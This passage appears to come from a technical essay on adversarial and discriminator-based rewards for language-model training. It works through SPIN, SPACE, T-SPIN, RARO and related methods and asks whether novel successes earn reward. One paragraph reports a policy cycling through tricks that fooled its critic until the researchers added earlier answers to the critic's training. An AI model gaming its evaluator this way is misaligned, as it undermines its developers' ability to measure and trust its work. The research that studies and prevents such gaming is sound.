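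*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that when a language model checked answers itself, its rejections were almost always right, but a substantial share of its acceptances were wrong. The paper treats rejected answers as known failures and accepted ones as unlabelled. Penalizing every rejected answer does little harm with a verifier like that. It does more harm with the rule-based verifier in the *TinyV* study, because many of that verifier's rejections were wrong.

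### Withholding reward from a mediocre answer

Some wrong penalties may even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of answers to one question. In the simplest version, where learning about one answer reveals nothing about the others, training raises an answer's score at the rate

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

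The policy converts each answer's score into a probability. The score changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, so the score of a common answer with a fairly good reward can grow faster than that of a rare answer with the best reward. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and many bad answers with a reward of −1 share the remaining 69%. The average reward is −0.44, so the mediocre answer's score grows at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372 and the best answer's at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014, about 26 times more slowly. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer at first becomes less likely.

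If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average reward falls to −0.98, the mediocre answer's score starts to drop, and the best answer's score grows at a rate of 0.020. The policy then moves directly toward the best answer. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

The same analysis identifies harmless errors. How far an answer's reward falls below the policy's starting average usually doesn't matter, so wrongly giving a low reward to any answer except the best one tends not to hurt. That exception is important for methods that presume failure, because they may reject the best answer.

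Errors on answers that the policy almost never gives are also harmless, at least for a while. This guarantee holds only if an answer's starting probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. It therefore doesn't excuse suppressing rare novel successes in a long run, because a rare success could have become common if it had earned its reward.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea on a language model by training Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. They gave either half credit for each constraint or credit only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, half credit could lead the model to learn that one and neglect the other, while all-or-nothing credit could lead it to learn both. When both were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work well.

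Withholding reward from a mediocre success is therefore most likely to help when the policy occasionally produces something better but produces the mediocre version much more often. It helps less if the two are similar, because practising the mediocre version then also teaches the better one. In the bookshelf example, laying a book flat on top of the others might count as a mediocre success. If the robot sometimes slides a book into a slot, withholding reward from the flat placement could push it toward the slots. Withholding reward from the third slot has no such benefit, because that placement is already as good as the ones in the photographs.

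If the model never produces the better version, withholding partial credit leaves it with nothing to learn from. In some of Shang and colleagues' experiments, the model learned both constraints quickly with half credit and failed with all-or-nothing credit. They cite earlier work in which developers gave partial credit first and all-or-nothing credit later. When full successes were very rare, this worked better than giving all-or-nothing credit from the start.

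## Can an output better than the examples earn reward?

Withholding reward for a placement in the third slot gains nothing, so a good training method would keep rewarding it. A discriminator tends to remove that reward, and more data doesn't help, because even the ideal discriminator gives a novel success the same score as a failure.

### Why anything new scores zero

The ideal discriminator, derived earlier, scores a state as D*(s) = p_ref(s) / (p_ref(s) + p_policy(s)). If a kind of success never occurs among the reference examples, p_ref(s) = 0. Once the policy reaches such a state,

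D*(s) = 0 / (0 + p_policy(s)) = 0,

and the reward −log(1 − D) is 0 too. The formula contains no term for how good the state is. A book in the third slot, a book on the floor and a book held up to the lens all earn nothing. If the reward is log D instead, all three rewards fall without limit.

Before the robot first uses the third slot, both densities are zero and the formula gives 0/0, so the loss doesn't constrain D there. A real network will probably give the first book placed there a fairly high score, because the image resembles the photographs of the other slots. If D is 0.8, the robot earns a reward of 1.61, which encourages it to use the slot again. But each use adds a negative example that no photograph offsets, so the reward shrinks as the robot learns to use the slot.

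Adding one photograph of the third slot to the original 80 would help only a little. If a tenth of the robot's states showed a book in that slot, D would be 0.11 and the reward 0.12.

This is an extreme case of Byrnes's objection that penalties on unfamiliar behaviour block new ideas. A high enough learned reward can outweigh a KL penalty, but here the discriminator's score is the whole reward.

### What can rescue a novel success

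Developers can give the discriminator only the features that matter to the task. Suppose its input records whether a book stands fully inside an open slot, but not which slot. The third slot then looks the same as the other two. If half of the robot's states are successes, D is 0.67 for all three slots and the reward is 1.10. But the developers have to know which features matter, and the discriminator can't penalize anything its input leaves out, such as a torn cover.

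Developers can also reward only the outcome, though most tasks have no automatic check for it. A switch at the back of each slot would reward the third slot as much as the others. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) uses a similar reward in mathematics. A language model proposes a counterexample to a false claim as one line of code, and a program tests whether it works, so an unusual counterexample can earn as much as a standard one. In the paper, training only on example counterexamples destroyed the model's ability to recognize true theorems, and reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward restored it.

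When no program can check the outcome, a judge can compare outputs, as long as the judge is allowed to prefer the new one. Ibarz and colleagues trained a Breakout agent that outscored its demonstrator, and such a judge compared all but the agent's earliest clips.

### Matching, beating and doing something new

Reported success with adversarial training can mean three things. The policy's outputs may match the examples in quality or style. They may be better than the examples on the same measure, for instance by having fewer mistakes. Or the policy may succeed in a way that none of the examples show.

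A policy can beat the examples without producing anything new. Suppose 80% of the reference answers to a question are right and 20% contain the same mistake. A policy that always gives the right answer is better than the references, but the ideal discriminator scores that answer lower than the mistake. The right answer gets D = 0.8/(0.8 + 1) = 0.44, while the mistake, which the policy no longer makes, gets D = 0.2/(0.2 + 0) = 1. Training therefore rewards the policy for making the mistake again.

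Real networks are not ideal discriminators, so experiments have to settle how much of this happens in practice.

### Self-play, where the model's own answer always loses

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, applied the presumption of failure to a language model without a separate discriminator. Their method, SPIN, starts from a model already trained on a set of reference answers. In each round, the current model p_t writes its own answer y′ to every prompt x. Training then produces a new model p that prefers the reference answer y, using the loss

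ℓ( λ log[p(y|x)/p_t(y|x)] − λ log[p(y′|x)/p_t(y′|x)] ), where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss falls when the new model makes y more likely and y′ less likely than the old model did. λ controls how far the model moves in each round. The reference answer y is always the chosen one and the model's own answer y′ is always the rejected one, even if y′ is better.

The best possible result is a copy of the reference distribution. Suppose p_t already matches it, so that y and y′ come from the same distribution. For any new model, the quantity inside ℓ then averages zero, because swapping y and y′ only flips its sign. Since ℓ is convex, the average loss can't be lower than ℓ(0) = log 2. The current model already achieves that loss, so no change to the model can lower it. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable λ, training doesn't stop anywhere else.

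Under ideal conditions, one round changes the model to

p_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ p_t(y|x) · (p_ref(y|x)/p_t(y|x))^(1/λ).

An answer that never appears among the references has p_ref = 0, so its probability drops to zero in a single round. Answers that are rare among the references also lose weight. For example, if the model gives an answer 20% of the time, the references contain it 0.2% of the time, and λ is 2, its weight falls to a tenth of its previous value.

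Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the trained model, and suggest that a changing target could raise that ceiling. Their references came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by OpenAI's models, so the ceiling in their experiments was the performance of other language models, although the paper describes the target as human.

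SPIN still raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16, with smaller gains each round. Such gains could happen even if the quality of the references set a ceiling. The main results don't include a score for the model that wrote the references, so they can't show whether SPIN matched or beat it.

### Why self-play declined, and what fixed it

Later experiments found that a model could get worse if it was trained with SPIN for too long. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B for five rounds with SPIN and with their own method, also called SPACE. The table gives the average score on ten tests and the score on one of them, the school maths test GSM8K.

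| Round | SPIN, average | SPIN, GSM8K | SPACE, average | SPACE, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 48.42 | 37.68 | 48.42 | 37.68 |
| 1 | 48.51 | 38.29 | 50.18 | 41.32 |
| 2 | 47.82 | 32.85 | 51.48 | 45.41 |
| 3 | 49.33 | 40.26 | 51.83 | 45.55 |
| 4 | 48.61 | 34.87 | 52.03 | 45.84 |
| 5 | 48.57 | 34.70 | 52.43 | 46.02 |

SPIN's average fell by only 0.76 points after its peak. Its GSM8K score fell by 5.56 points and finished below the starting model's, but that score had also risen and fallen in earlier rounds, so the peak may be partly luck.

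Wang and colleagues blame SPIN's loss function, which depends only on the gap between the two answers. If y and y′ are identical, the gap is zero for every model, so the loss provides no training signal. The loss also allows the model to make both answers less likely, as long as the reference answer's probability falls more slowly, and this happened in their experiments.

SPACE scores the two answers separately. Write r(y) for log[p(y|x)/p_t(y|x)]. With equal numbers of reference and model answers, its loss is

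−log σ(r(y)) − log σ(−r(y′)).

If y and y′ are identical, this loss is smallest at r = 0, so training keeps the model from drifting. Wang and colleagues prove that the optimum is still the reference distribution and that a model which reaches it stays there.

SPACE uses the same labels as SPIN, counting every answer from the model as a negative, yet its performance rose in all five rounds. This suggests that SPIN's decline came mostly from the form of its loss and less from the growing number of wrong labels. Neither method can preserve a novel success, because both have the same optimum.

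Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, made a different repair. On Zephyr-7B and a slightly different set of ten tests, SPIN peaked at 41.14 in the third round and fell to 40.62 by the fifth. Their method, T-SPIN, rose to 43.47. It adds an answer y₀ from the original model and uses the loss

ℓ( α log p(y|x) − α log p(y′|x) ) + β ℓ( α log p(y′|x) − α log p(y₀|x) ),

with α = 1 and, after the first round, β = 0.1. The current model's answer loses to the reference but beats the original model's answer. That comparison still gives training a direction when y and y′ become alike.

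T-SPIN also stops dividing by the previous model's probabilities. Under SPIN, nearly half of the answers had a higher reward but a lower probability, so the model could satisfy the loss and still be unlikely to write the reference answer.

Without the comparison to y₀, the method levelled off at 41.79 but did not decline after the third round. Removing the division may therefore explain some of the stability. The new comparison gives the model's own answers only a little credit. When all three answers are equally likely, the second term cancels only a tenth of the downward push on y′. The comparison also assumes, without any check, that later answers are better than earlier ones.

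### A critic that may call a tie

Self-play compares answers only by who wrote them. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead trains a critic to reason about both answers before deciding. The method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it sees that answer and an expert's, but not the policy's reasoning, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

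| Critic's verdict | Policy's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer is better | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.6 | 0.55 (0.5 for poetry) |
| Policy's answer is better | 1 | 0 |

A critic that can't tell the answers apart and guesses would be right half the time, earning an average reward of 0.5. Calling a tie earns 0.55, so the critic should call one whenever its chance of identifying the expert's answer is below 55%. A policy answer as good as the expert's can then earn 0.6 instead of counting as a failure. After about 150 training steps, the critic called a tie in roughly 70% of cases.

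The puzzle game Countdown shows why this helps. The policy must combine four numbers to make 24. With 1, 2, 3 and 4, the expert might write 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and the policy (1 + 2 + 3) × 4. Both are correct, so checking the arithmetic gives the critic no basis for preferring either.

The tie option has a limit, however. The critic is told to judge which answer is better, but it is rewarded for identifying the expert's. If it recognizes the policy's style, it earns more by choosing the expert's answer, even when the policy's is better. An original answer that the critic recognizes as the policy's can therefore earn less than one it mistakes for the expert's.

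The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Countdown and on DeepMath, a set of general maths problems. For poetry, it gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published poem its prompt was based on. "Reference always preferred" gives the best result from three rounds of a method much like SPIN.

| Training | Countdown (1.5B model) | DeepMath (7B model) | Poetry (7B model) |
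|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Copying the references | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| Reference always preferred | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reward from an answer checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | none available |

On Countdown, always preferring the reference gave 40.4% after one round but 32.2% after three. RARO did much better, but it also used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, so the tie option can't account for the whole difference. In a smaller DeepMath experiment, removing the tie option lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 38.6%. Each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so the drop is weak evidence.

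No policy beat its references here. On Countdown and DeepMath none could have, because the references were correct by design. Those two tasks test how closely a policy can match them. GPT-5 wrote the Countdown solutions, and Cai and colleagues discarded the puzzles it couldn't solve. The DeepMath references were the answer key.

A policy can beat its references in poetry, but GPT-5 preferred RARO's poem in only 25.0% of comparisons, even when the critic chose among several candidates. Some of those preferred poems may have been better than the originals. The rewards also rose and fell repeatedly during poetry training. Cai and colleagues don't know how much of this was harmful instability and how much came from several styles being equally good.

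The presumption was still useful. The policy tended to cycle through tricks that fooled the critic. Cai and colleagues prevented this by taking half of the critic's training pairs from the policy's earlier answers. Without those pairs, accuracy in the smaller experiment fell to 35.4%.

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses a simpler reward, the judge's probability that an answer is a reference. According to the paper, maximizing such a reward against an ideal discriminator in the method of Damani and colleagues amounts to minimizing the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The average reward is therefore highest, at 0.5, when the policy matches the reference distribution exactly. If a fifth of the policy's answers were novel successes and the rest followed the reference distribution, the average would fall to 0.44.

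The judge receives only final answers, as RARO's critic does, so a new line of reasoning does not lower the policy's reward if it leads to a familiar answer.

### Tying the discriminator to correct answers

Other methods also judge the reasoning, which risks penalizing reasoning that is unfamiliar. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reduces that risk by rewarding a correct final answer separately. The method splits the policy's reasoning into slices of about 320 tokens (word fragments), and a discriminator marks each slice sound or unsound. The policy earns 1 for a correct final answer, plus the fraction of its slices marked sound.

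The discriminator earns reward for distinguishing the policy's slices from reference slices written by DeepSeek-R1. It also earns reward when its marks agree with whether the final answer was correct. This second reward encourages it to accept the policy's reasoning when that reasoning leads to a correct answer.

Suppose a policy reaches the right answer by a route so unfamiliar that the discriminator rejects every slice. The answer still earns 1 under Liu and colleagues' rule, which adds the correctness reward and the discriminator reward. It earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, under the rule of Damani and colleagues, which gives D for a correct output and nothing for an incorrect one. The drawback of adding the two rewards is that a wrong answer whose slices all pass also earns 1.

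Liu and colleagues tested the method on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, and that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 43.7% to 53.7%. The table shows how the Qwen model's score depends on the discriminator.

| Training | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only, no discriminator | 56.3 |
| Fixed discriminator | 58.6 |
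| Discriminator rewarded for agreeing with correctness | 59.4 |
| Discriminator rewarded for recognizing the source | 60.2 |
| Both rewards | 61.3 |

Rewarding the discriminator for recognizing the source, which is the presumption of failure, helped when the policy also had a reward for correct answers. The differences between the last three rows are small, since one problem is worth 3.3 points. The results don't show whether either policy beat its reference, because they don't include DeepSeek-R1's own score.

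In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues directly tested how closely a policy matched its examples. They trained a discriminator on reasoning from Google's Gemini and asked human experts to tell the policy's reasoning from Gemini's. The experts succeeded 82.3% of the time before adversarial training and 55.9% after it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The policy had learned to imitate Gemini's style, but this result doesn't show that it reasoned better.

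In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) argue that labelling all the policy's reasoning as negative trains the discriminator to recognize style. They instead label the policy's reasoning as positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's. The negatives are reasoning with a different final answer and expert reasoning with errors they inserted.

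With this change, a new route to the expert's answer no longer scores 0. Such a route occurs only among the positives, so an ideal discriminator scores it 1. A different final answer still scores 0, even if the expert was wrong. When the expert's answers are all correct, checking for agreement with them is the same as using an answer key.

The best of the method's three versions beat ordinary copying in seven of nine combinations of model and task. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 85.8% with the method and 70.1% with copying. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, a Llama model did worse with the method's best version (43.3%) than with copying (47.2%). The method differs from copying in more than its labels, so this comparison can't show how much the relabelling helped.

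### Testing for a new kind of success

None of these experiments directly tests whether a new kind of success keeps its reward. Test scores count correct answers without recording whether the references contain anything similar. The student model in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* scored 0.4 points higher than its teacher, which is weak evidence that it surpassed the teacher and doesn't show whether it had found anything new.

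A more direct test would remove one kind of success from the references and track the reward it earns during training. In Countdown, researchers could remove every reference solution that uses division, while keeping puzzles that can be solved with or without it. An exact checker would find the policy's correct solutions of both kinds. If the reward for correct solutions with division fell as they became more common, while the reward for other correct solutions held steady, the discriminator would be suppressing a real success because it was missing from the references.
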